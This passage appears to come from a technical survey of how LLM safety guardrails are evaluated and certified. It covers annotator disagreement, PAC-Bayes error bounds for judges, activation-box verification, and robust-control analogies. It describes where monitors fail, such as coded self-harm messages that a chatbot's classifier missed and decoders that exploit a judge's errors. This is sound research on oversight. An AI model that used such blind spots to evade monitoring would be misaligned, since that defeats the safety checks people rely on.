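Benchmarks contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic does. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They looked for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and checked whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. In a blinded review of 600 randomly chosen conversations, clinicians found such signs in six. A language model judge flagged all six, plus five of the other 594.

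This is a good result on real traffic, but six cases are too few to establish a low miss rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of cases caught runs from 54 to 100 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, the judge would have to catch 59 cases out of 59. At one case per hundred conversations, clinicians would need to read about 5,900 conversations to find that many.

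Ash's built-in safety classifier did less well. It detected 456 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged in the full audit, and clinicians confirmed signs of risk in 80 of the others. Even if all 456 detections were correct, the classifier missed 15 per cent of the true cases in this group. However, the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations.

### How far annotators agree

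Human labels are the standard for all these error rates, and their reliability depends on the material. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people checked 128 labels in a guardrail dataset; one agreed with all of them and the other with 99.2 per cent. They were reviewing labels and explanations, which makes agreement easier than labelling from scratch. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses reference verdicts in place of human labels. These verdicts matched the human labels on 92 per cent of items from PKU-SafeRLHF and 93 per cent of items from the WildGuardMix dataset.

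Agreement is much lower on borderline cases, where a guardrail's verdict matters most. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected WildGuardMix prompts that a set of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. New annotators matched the dataset's original labels on 72 per cent of these prompts. Their agreement with each other was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

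People agree less about some kinds of harm than others. For *DisaBench* (2026), annotators judged whether model responses were harmful to disabled people, and their average kappa was 0.31. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity. A fifth annotator settled 143 disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall rate of harm from 17.5 to 23.6 per cent. Developers sometimes drop disputed cases from a test set to get clean labels, which would have hidden that increase.

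Language models used as annotators disagree with each other too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label responses about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the items.

### What a majority vote discards

Oesterling and colleagues also studied why people disagree, using a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question instead of refusing. The instructions were unclear about whether such responses were safe, so clearer rules might have reduced this disagreement.

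Different groups of raters also reached different verdicts. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters tended to call the response unsafe, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. Most demographic groups in the study judged some conversations unsafe that the overall majority judged safe.

A majority vote discards this information. If 60 of 123 people call a response unsafe, it gets the same "safe" label as one that nobody objects to, and flagging it counts as a false alarm for a guardrail. A transfer bound could replace the majority label with the share of raters who objected, since c* can take any value between 0 and 1. Datasets would then have to keep individual votes, and some of those votes will reflect misunderstandings.

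In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harm of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts of middling to fairly high harm, although the researchers had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts. The content of the prompts explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Raters' backgrounds and values explained 2 per cent on their own and 7 per cent when the model allowed for combinations of traits. A demographically balanced panel would therefore still leave most of the variation.

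### Harm that one output does not show

When harm depends on who the user is, even perfect agreement about the text would not determine whether a response is harmful. *HRGuard* (2026) tests models on conversations about manipulation in relationships and scores them according to whether the user is the attacker or the victim. The worst result with an attacker is helping them, and the best result with a victim is intervening to protect them, so a refusal that would be fine for an attacker falls short for a victim. A guardrail that reads only the response cannot determine which score applies.

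The information needed to judge a message can be in earlier messages. One of Ash's users set up a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and colours stood for the level of risk. When the user later sent only the shapes and colours, the safety classifier did not flag them. An annotator who saw only those messages would also have labelled them harmless, so the classifier's verdict would have been scored as correct.

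Detectors that track risk across a whole conversation are hard to calibrate. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that one such detector flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample when its threshold was calibrated on one dataset, but none of about 1,000 ordinary chats when the threshold was calibrated on another.

Other harms arise only from many outputs together. A thousand fake product reviews can mislead buyers even if each one is an unremarkable opinion. The transfer bound averages c* over single outputs, and here c* is close to zero for each one. The bound would therefore leave out the harm even if the cost model had no error on single outputs. To include it, developers would have to redefine an output as a whole conversation, or as everything one account produces, and then collect labels for those larger units.

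### Error rates that fit a transfer bound

A transfer bound needs an error rate from a random sample of the base model's outputs, labelled regardless of the guardrail's verdict. The filter formula requires misses as a share of harmful outputs, while the bound based on the factor W requires misses as a share of all outputs.

A judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it misses, is easy to confuse with its misses as a share of all responses. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts labelled a stratified random sample of 270 responses and found that the automated judge had missed 26 harmful ones. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6 per cent, but that is the share of all 270 responses. The judge's reported precision implies that about 195 of them were harmful, so the false negative rate is about 13 per cent. Each figure could go into the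 matching bound for that study's models and prompts. With W at 7, the 9.6 per cent figure gives an upper limit of 67 per cent on released misses.

A sample that favours difficult cases can still be useful if researchers record how they drew it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 responses to jailbreak attempts, and the automated grader had caught 69 per cent of the ones the annotator considered successful attacks. But the grader had abstained or given conflicting verdicts on 538 of the 618. The researchers could estimate the miss rate for the full dataset by weighting each group by its size in that dataset.

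No such correction can recover overall miss rates from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed. The rates from Eiras and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues come from fixed collections of other models' outputs. Developers can use these rates to compare guardrails, or to see what the filter formula gives under pessimistic assumptions, but the rates do not measure a developer's own decoder.

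The random review of Ash's conversations has the right form, at least for one product and one kind of risk. The judge missed nothing in 600 conversations, so with 95 per cent confidence it misses cases in at most 0.5 per cent of all such conversations. If a decoder used that judge as a filter with W at 7, the limit would be 3.5 per cent. That is more than three times the share of conversations in which clinicians found any sign of risk, so the limit would have no practical use without many more labels.

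The earlier estimate that label errors can add 26 percentage points to a bound assumed that 1 per cent of labels were wrong, but the real rate can be higher. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the annotator labelled 124 responses twice and changed the verdict on nine. At least one verdict in each of those nine pairs must be wrong, so the average error rate over the two rounds was at least 3.6 per cent. With the coverage coefficient still at 7, a 3.6 per cent error rate adds √(7 × 0.036), or 50 percentage points. The figure would be smaller for outputs that are easier to label, but this calculation misses any mistake the annotator made in both rounds.

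## Attempts to certify the harm model itself

Guardrail error rates come from tests on samples. Two papers from 2026 instead try to prove properties of the harm model. One bounds how often a guardrail disagrees with labels, and the other checks whether a classifier flags every point in a region that represents harmful text.

### A bound on a judge's error

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) fine-tunes existing guardrails on labelled examples and bounds the error R of the resulting judge. R is the probability that the judge's verdict differs from the label on a new prompt and a response written by a fixed language model, the generator.

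If developers fix a judge before they see the labels, its error rate on n labelled examples, R̂, is a fair estimate of R. Fine-tuning on those examples makes the estimate unreliable, because training picks a judge that does well on them. Developers usually address this by holding some labelled examples back from training. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead lets them use the same examples to train the judge and to calculate the bound.

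Before looking at the data, they divide the permitted failure probability β among all the judges that training could produce. Short descriptions earn large shares, so a judge that takes K bits to write down gets a share of about 2^(−K). Training may then pick any judge, and the bound depends on the share that the chosen one holds:

$$h(\hat R, R)\;\le\;\frac{K\ln 2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}$$

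Here h is the function from C-SafeGen's bound, K includes a few bits that record the description's length, and β is 0.05. Suppose a judge has an error of 0.15 on its training examples and an 80-bit description, so K is 91 bits. The bound on R is then about 0.34 with 792 examples and about 0.16 with 300,000.

The description only has to cover the change that training made, not the whole language model, which could never fit in eighty bits. The original guardrail adds nothing to the description's length because it existed before the labelled sample. Developers usually fine-tune with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trained matrices to them. Describing even these matrices takes far too many bits for a useful bound. One LoRA version of Llama Guard 3 takes about 2 million bits, or 6.6 bits for each of the 300,567 training examples in BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled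 answers. A safe/unsafe label carries at most one bit, so matrices of that size could in principle have memorized every label.

Lamb and colleagues therefore use a much smaller update. Its most compact form trains one number per layer of the guardrail, then rounds each number to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. For the 32 layers of Llama Guard 3 8B, these values take 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for every layer would add 512 bits, so their version, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, for a total of 80 bits.

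### Certificates for five guardrails

The experiments cover two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the five models on each of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
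| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

The certified error for standard LoRA is 1.000 throughout, so it rules out no error rate. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT certificates are close to the test errors, so the statistical method works. But the judges with the best certificates make more mistakes than the judges without a useful one. On Egida, standard LoRA has the lower test error for every model.

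A bound computed on held-out examples avoids this conflict because it doesn't depend on the length of the description. Lamb and colleagues kept 33,396 BeaverTails examples for testing, and the LoRA version of Llama Guard 3 8B had an error of 0.140 on them. Hoeffding's inequality, adjusted for picking the best of six settings, turns this into a bound of about 0.15, compared with the LoRA-GT certificate of 0.200 for the same model. On Egida, where the test set has only 196 examples, the same calculation gives 0.22, compared with a certificate of 0.382.

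Lamb and colleagues' comparison supports this. Held-out bounds were tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds once the researchers set aside about 10 per cent of the examples on the two small benchmarks, or 1 per cent on Aegis. When they set aside less, the PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter, by up to 0.27 on Egida. They also value PAC-Bayes for showing which features of a judge are associated with reliable generalization, which a held-out bound cannot do.

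The theorem assumes independent examples, each with one true label. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fits these assumptions poorly, because its 333,963 annotations cover only 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs and annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68 per cent of the time. Dropping the repeats would loosen the best certificate by less than a percentage point, because the description is so short. Disagreement has a larger effect. If the agreement figure is for pairs of annotators, even a judge that always gave the majority label would contradict at least 9 per cent of the individual labels. Part of the 0.169 therefore reflects disagreement among annotators.

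### When the judge filters the outputs

A certificate holds for one generator, one decoding procedure, one system prompt and one distribution of prompts. If any of these changes, Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation on labelled examples from the new distribution. The BeaverTails certificates thus apply to answers that Alpaca-7B gave to deliberately provocative questions. The Egida certificates apply to a mixture of ten models and do not transfer to any one of them.

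If the judge only monitors outputs, the certificate is directly useful because the share of outputs the judge flags differs from the share labelled harmful by at most R. Using the judge to steer decoding, however, changes the decoding procedure. Once the judge filters outputs, the released outputs come from a different distribution, and the certificate no longer covers them.

A weaker bound survives for a simple filter. Every harmful output that the judge accepts is a judge error, so outputs that are both harmful and accepted make up at most a share R of all outputs. If the judge accepts a share q, then

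$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{accepted})\;\le\;\frac{R}{q}$$

where "harmful" means that the label is unsafe. With the best BeaverTails certificate, 0.169, and an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, at most 19 per cent of accepted outputs are harmful. Annotators marked about 45 per cent of the BeaverTails pairs safe, and a judge that accepted that share would have a limit of 38 per cent, compared with 55 per cent harmful before filtering. At an acceptance rate of 14 per cent, as on the jailbreak prompt in the earlier filter example, the limit is above 100 per cent.

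These figures apply to a filter that refuses after one rejection. If the decoder resamples until the judge accepts, q must be the lowest acceptance rate for any prompt, since the judge's mistakes can fall mostly on one prompt with few acceptable answers. The certified error is also an average over prompts, so it does not limit the error on a particular jailbreak.

Even the 19 per cent limit is useful only if the generator often produces harmful outputs. If 5 per cent of its outputs are harmful, a judge that accepts everything has an error of 0.05, which is already below the limit. A certificate that covered only misses would help, because R also counts false alarms. The theorem allows any loss between 0 and 1, including one that counts only misses, but Lamb and colleagues report no such certificate.

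They do certify the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the label. This score is the ε² in the transfer bound, measured against labels. The best certificate on BeaverTails is 0.129. For best-of-10 sampling, where the coverage coefficient is 5.3, the bound on harm is therefore the mean learned cost plus 83 percentage points, which is √(5.3 × 0.129).

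Developers could renew the certificate by labelling outputs from the steered decoder, but those labels alone would bound the decoder's rate of labelled harm, with no need to divide by q.

### The worst point in a region

A bound on average error does not identify which outputs the judge gets wrong. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee that covers every input of a certain kind, because one failed attack does not show that others would fail. For image classifiers, researchers can prove that no small change to the pixels alters the verdict. Text has no comparable notion of a small change, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

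Kezins and colleagues therefore work with the classifier's internal numbers. A guardrail of the type they study has two parts. The backbone, a large network, turns a text into a list x of d numbers, called its activations. The head then computes a harm score

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

from a weight for each number and a constant b, and the classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ. To represent harmful text as a region, they run harmful examples through the backbone and draw a box around the resulting points, with a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i in each direction.

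The lowest score in the box is easy to find. Because σ always increases, the point with the lowest w·x + b also has the lowest score, and each direction contributes to that sum separately. If the weight w_i is positive, the worst value is the lower limit, and if it is negative, the worst value is the upper limit. Hence

$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i\,l_i+\sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i\,u_i$$

and the classifier flags the whole box exactly when σ(z_min) is above τ. The calculation involves no approximation and takes one pass over the d directions.

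For example, a head might have weights 2 and −1, a constant of −1 and a threshold of 0.5. Two harmful examples with activations (1, 0) and (3, 2) give sums of 1 and 3 and scores of 0.73 and 0.95, so the classifier flags both. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first direction and from 0 to 2 in the second. The lowest score in the box is 0.27, at the corner (1, 2), where the sum is −1. The box fails because of this corner, which lies away from both examples, even though the classifier flags them both. Kezins and colleagues reduce such empty corners by rotating the box to follow the spread of the points and by drawing several boxes around separate clusters.

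### Why every box failed

They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 harmful examples in ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Every configuration, with one box or several, contained a point that the classifier would pass as safe. Lowering the threshold until the classifier caught all the harmful examples in a small evaluation set did not change this.

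Each single box had to fail, because it was drawn around all 10,000 examples and at least one of them scored below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B. Kezins and colleagues rightly present these low scores as confirmation that the failures are real and don't come only from empty corners of the boxes, but running the classifier on the examples was enough to find the failures. With several boxes, failure is less certain because clustering can leave outlying examples outside every box.

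The labels on the examples are uncertain too. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements and labelled each one by the type of prompt that produced it. When people checked ordinary statements from 62 toxic prompts, they judged 42 to be toxic. Kezins and colleagues do not say which labels they used. One of the two failures they print pairs a list of sexist remarks with a reply about news articles, and the correct label depends on whether the classifier is meant to judge the remarks or the reply.

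### Coverage of a fitted distribution

A second type of region gives a percentage instead of a pass or a fail. Kezins and colleagues fit one or more normal distributions to the harmful points. The head's sum w·x + b then also follows a normal distribution within each cluster, with some mean m and standard deviation s, and the share of the cluster above the threshold is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-m}{s}\right)$$

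where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over clusters by size gives what they call certified coverage. The table compares it with results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, which they also used to choose the thresholds. The standard threshold balances misses against false alarms, and the low one catches all 100 harmful examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two are the same.

| Classifier | Harmful examples flagged, standard threshold | Certified coverage, standard threshold | Certified coverage, low threshold | Harmless examples flagged, low threshold |
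|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 | 90% | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 80% | 80% | 3 |
| BERT | 86 | 55% | 100% | 59 |

Certified coverage does not track how well the classifiers work. Llama-3.1-8B caught every harmful example with three false alarms, but its coverage is lower than GPT-2's. BERT caught about as many harmful examples as GPT-2 but has much lower coverage. The percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but no theorem limits how far those distributions are from the real one. BERT's 100 per cent is a rounded figure, and one of the harmful examples behind it scored 0.070, below the low threshold of 0.13. A classifier that flagged everything would also have 100 per cent coverage, and GPT-2 comes close to flagging everything at the low threshold.

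### A specification made of activations

Whatever their shape, the regions are specifications, like a cost model, because they state formally what counts as harmful. They are also learned, because Kezins and colleagues build them from the last-layer activations of the classifier under test. The classifier's training therefore determines where harmful texts lie and how far they spread. If the backbone represents a kind of harmful text as harmless and the sample has no example of it, the text falls outside every region, and a proof about the regions would not reveal the miss. The proof covers only the head, and Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee about the backbone and that kinds of harm absent from the sample get no certificate.

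Like any learned classifier, a region has its own error rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, a box built from 9,900 harmful examples contained only 23 per cent of 100 new ones. Even if that box had passed, the certificate would have covered less than a quarter of the harmful text it was supposed to represent. Using several boxes raised coverage to at most 28 per cent. A normal distribution that ignores correlations between directions reached 97 per cent.

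Kezins and colleagues attribute the 23 per cent to how the larger model scatters its representations of harm. The number of directions alone explains much of that figure. In any one direction, about one new point in 5,000 falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 directions. If the directions were independent, only about 44 per cent of new points would land inside the box, even if they came from the same distribution as the old ones.

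Regions also correspond poorly to sentences, a problem that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the embedding gap in *NLP Verification*. Most points in a region correspond to no sentence, and nobody can turn a point back into text to check. A region can also include sentences with the wrong meaning. In their example, a region is meant to cover questions that ask whether the user is talking to a human, but a language model reworded one such question to ask only whether the listener enjoys conversation. If that rewording lies inside the region, a verified classifier must treat it as a question about being human. Casadio and colleagues also found that smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences, and that building regions from reworded sentences makes them easier to verify and helps them contain more new sentences.

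### Where the chain of standards ends

Each certificate relies on a further standard. A proof about a decoder uses a harm model as its standard. Lamb and colleagues appeal to labels to justify trust in that model, and Kezins and colleagues appeal to a region of activations. The labels and the region also need justification. Another model could check them, but it would need its own certificate. The regress stops only where people accept a standard without proof, which for text is a set of human labels.

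A guardrail may be trained on labels produced by other models rather than directly on human labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples, for which several Qwen models voted on the labels of unannotated material, with a small human-labelled set as a reference. Another Qwen model then helped to correct the labels. This does not weaken a certificate against human labels, because the bound covers the guardrail's errors whatever their cause. Training on the certification sample would be a problem, because the theorem requires a starting point independent of that sample. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap.

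Labels can also come from models. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) asked human annotators to judge whole conversations. If the annotators called a conversation unsafe, a jury of three language models, chosen for its agreement with another guardrail, WildGuard, decided whether the response was unsafe. A certificate that uses the response labels would therefore depend partly on what WildGuard classifies as harmful. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by treating a conversation as unsafe if either the prompt or the response is labelled unsafe, which reproduces the human vote.

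Nobody can prove that a label matches true harm, because true harm has no formal definition, so ending at human labels is not in itself a defect. The same is true of hand-written specifications. Tetteh and Fleming's simulated robots had a speed limit, but a proof that a robot obeys the limit does not show that the limit, which someone chose on other grounds, prevents injuries.

Labels are still a weaker standard to certify against than a speed limit. Engineers can apply a speed limit to any case in the same way, but labels cover only the outputs in the sample, and a second annotator may disagree with them. Label errors also add to the judge's errors. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a certified error of 0.169 against labels becomes 0.219 against true harm. At 90 per cent acceptance, the upper bound on the share of accepted outputs that are harmful then rises from 19 to 24 per cent.

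A chain that ends at the classifier's own activations has a more serious problem, because those activations can contain the same errors they are supposed to expose. If the backbone represents a harmful answer as harmless, people who label the released outputs can still catch it. Labelers also make mistakes, but the decoder has not searched for answers that exploit them, as it does with the errors of the model that steers it.

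## Model mismatch in robust control

Control engineers also prove results about models of machines, and a machine that differs from its model can fail despite a correct proof. After several such failures in the 1970s and early 1980s, engineers began to prove results for every machine in a set around the model. The resulting theory, robust control, gives the amount of mismatch under which a guarantee still holds, provided that the real machine belongs to the set.

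### A tank with two unmodelled lags

The plant is the physical system, such as an aircraft or a water tank, and the controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands. They form a feedback loop because each command changes the plant and therefore the next measurement. The loop is stable if it settles after a disturbance. Nominal stability means the loop is stable when the plant matches the model exactly. Robust stability means the same controller gives a stable loop for every plant in an uncertainty set.

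Suppose that a pump fills or drains a tank, and that in the model the level changes at exactly the commanded rate. Engineers call this plant an integrator and write it as G(s) = 1/s, where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The controller sets the rate to k times the gap e between the target and the level, so in the model

$$\dot e = -k\,e, \qquad e(t)=e(0)\,e^{-kt}$$

The gap shrinks to zero for every positive gain k, and a larger k closes it faster.

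Now suppose that the real pump and valve each respond with a lag of 0.1 seconds. The true plant is then

$$G'(s)=\frac{1}{s\,(0.1s+1)^2}$$

and the behaviour of the loop depends on the roots of

$$0.01s^3+0.2s^2+s+k=0$$

The loop is stable if every root has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, this happens exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means 0.2 > 0.01k, or k < 20. At k = 20 the level oscillates indefinitely at 10 radians per second, about 1.6 cycles a second, and at higher gains the oscillations grow.

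The lags hardly matter at k = 1, because the gap takes seconds to close. At k = 20, the model predicts that the gap falls by nearly two thirds in 0.05 seconds, which is faster than the pump can respond. The proof of stability for every k is still correct, but it applies only to the model 1/s, which omits the lags.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

In *Editorial*, their introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, Safonov and Fan (1997) trace robust control to disappointments with linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design. LQG starts from a linear model with random noise and computes the controller that minimizes a weighted average of squared deviations and squared commands. In simulations of moderately rough seas, one LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. A design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had poor results. Theorists had guaranteed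 that controllers would be stable and even optimal if the plant model was accurate enough, but they had not worked out how accurate it needed to be.

The theory did guarantee margins for controllers that measure every state variable of the plant directly. With those measurements, the optimal loop stays stable if the true gain is at least half its modelled value, with no upper limit. It also tolerates a phase shift (a delay measured as part of a cycle) of up to 60 degrees. Most real controllers lack some of those measurements, so LQG adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing variables from noisy data and the model.

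Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain once the filter is in the loop. The paper's abstract is three words long: "There are none." His counterexample has two state variables, one command u and one measurement y:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v$$

The noise w disturbs the plant with intensity σ, and v is measurement noise. A weight q sets how heavily the design penalizes deviations compared with commands. Doyle then let the true plant multiply each command by m, while the filter continued to use the modelled value of 1. The loop can be stable only if

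$$m<1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$$

With q and σ both equal to 1, the loop is stable for m between about 0.92 and 1.06. With both equal to 10,000, a 0.01% increase in m makes it unstable. The controller is optimal for the model in both cases, and the optimization does not penalize a thin margin.

The margins shrink as the designer penalizes large commands less or assumes more noise in the plant. Engineers had often made those changes as rough ways to reduce a design's sensitivity. Doyle also noted that the problem can occur in plants that are stable without control. He advised testing the margins of each design, since the theory guaranteed no margins that held for every design.

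### Adaptive controllers with stability proofs

An adaptive controller is meant to cope with an inaccurate model by adjusting its own gains while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, several research groups had proved that such controllers were stable for plants with unknown parameters. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined the assumptions of those proofs in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Each proof assumes that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which is the number of poles of its transfer function (roots of the denominator) minus the number of zeros (roots of the numerator). In the tank example, the model has a relative degree of one, but the true plant has a relative degree of three.

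Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that the designer models as 2/(s + 1), with two extra poles that the model omits:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The omitted part of the plant settles about 15 times as fast as the modelled part and does not change the response to slow signals. One of the simplest adaptive algorithms was run on this plant with various commands and output disturbances.

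| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3.0 | Output settles for a long time, then unstable |

The failures come from the rule for adjusting the gains. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the tracking error e times a signal w from the loop. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, say e = a sin(ωt + φ) and w = b + c sin ωt, their product has a nonzero average, and the accumulated change is

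$$\int_0^t w\,e\;dt'=\frac{ac\cos\varphi}{2}\,t+\text{bounded terms}$$

The gain therefore drifts steadily as long as the error persists, unless cos φ is zero. The drift does no harm in the model, where the loop is stable at any positive feedback gain. With the extra poles, the loop is unstable at fixed feedback gains above about 17. The simulations started at a gain of 0.65, but any persistent disturbance, however small, can carry the gain towards that limit. Halving the disturbance makes the loop take about four times as long to fail. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop also delays signals by half a cycle, so the error reinforces itself and the loop fails sooner.

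Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, because every physical plant has unmodelled fast dynamics and some disturbance. The argument continued for years, and when they published a journal version in 1985, the editor added a note on the debate their work had provoked and a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control. Later work repaired some of the theory. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states can all be measured, using an algorithm that keeps the adapted parameters inside a boundary.

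### Additive, multiplicative and parametric uncertainty

Theorems in robust control explicitly account for possible errors in the model. In a 1981 paper on multivariable feedback design, Doyle and Stein argue that no model is complete without an assessment of its errors, and they describe several ways to specify those errors.

A parametric set keeps the form of the model and lets its numbers vary within limits. It suits errors with a known cause, such as changes in aerodynamic coefficients with flight conditions, or in a power plant's properties with slag and coal composition. For the tank, a parametric set might be all plants b/s with b between 0.8 and 1.2. Every positive k stabilizes every plant in this set, so the loop is robustly stable over this set even at k = 100. The true loop fails at k = 20 because of the lag, which the set leaves out because it allows only for errors in the pump's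 strength.

Additive and multiplicative sets limit the size of the error without specifying its form. They describe a plant by its response to sine waves. At frequency ω, the complex number G(jω) records how much the plant amplifies a sine wave and how far it shifts its phase. An additive set contains every plant G′ with

$$|G'(j\omega)-G(j\omega)|\le \ell_a(\omega)$$

and a multiplicative set contains every plant with

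$$G'(j\omega)=\big(1+L(j\omega)\big)\,G(j\omega),\qquad |L(j\omega)|\le \ell_m(\omega)$$

Both sets also need a technical condition, that G′ and G have the same number of unstable modes. Doyle and Stein prefer the multiplicative form because the relative error stays the same when the controller multiplies the plant. For the tank, the two lags give

$$L(s)=\frac{1}{(0.1s+1)^2}-1$$

The size of this error is 20 per cent at 1 radian per second and 112 per cent at 10. Doyle and Stein describe this pattern as typical. They say models are accurate for slow signals, but for fast enough ones even the phase of the response is unknown, and the relative error reaches 100 per cent or more.

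An error bound of this kind can also cover dynamics that engineers understand well but deliberately leave out to keep the model simple, so the proof still accounts for them.

### The small-gain theorem

The main tool for checking a whole set at once is the small-gain theorem, which goes back to *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966). The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. The theorem says that a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than one. A signal then shrinks on every trip around the loop, so its sum over all trips is finite. The theorem uses only the two gains, so it applies even if the other details of the systems are unknown.

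To use the theorem, engineers separate the error L from the rest of the loop. A signal that leaves L passes through the controller and the modelled plant and returns to L multiplied, apart from its sign, by

$$T(s)=\frac{G(s)K(s)}{1+G(s)K(s)}$$

where K is the controller. For the tank, K = k and T = k/(s + k). The loop is stable for every plant in the multiplicative set if it is nominally stable and

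$$\ell_m(\omega)<\frac{1}{|T(j\omega)|}=\sqrt{1+\frac{\omega^2}{k^2}}\quad\text{for every }\omega$$

The table compares the error from the two lags with the largest error that the test permits.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Error from the lags | Permitted, k = 10 | Permitted, k = 20 | Permitted, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
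| 20 | 1.13 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 10.05 | 5.10 | 3.48 |

At k = 10 there is room at every frequency. At k = 30 the error is too large at 10 radians per second. The limit can be found exactly by writing x for 0.1ω. The square of the error is x²(x² + 4)/(1 + x²)², and the test reduces to

$$k^2<\frac{100\,x^2(1+x^2)^2}{2x^2-1}\quad\text{whenever }x^2>\tfrac12$$

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 400, so the test passes for every k below 20. This is the same limit the cubic gave. The test becomes tight at 10 radians per second, the frequency at which the true loop oscillates.

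The small-gain test ignores phase, so it often gives a limit below the true one. If the pump had a pure delay of 0.1 seconds instead of the two lags, the true limit would be about 15.7 and the test would give 14.8. The test is still no stricter than necessary for the whole set of plants within the error bound, since Doyle and Stein show that if it fails, some plant in that set makes the loop unstable. In the delay example, that plant differs from the real one, but its error is no larger in size.

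### Errors in several places

A machine has many components, each with its own error. Engineers can combine these errors into one matrix Δ and apply the small-gain test to its size, but the test then also accounts for errors that could never occur.

Consider two tanks with pump errors δ₁ and δ₂. Suppose that the loop passes a signal from the second pump's error to the first with a gain of 10, and from the first to the second with a gain of 0.1. With M for the matrix of these gains, the loop is on the edge of instability when

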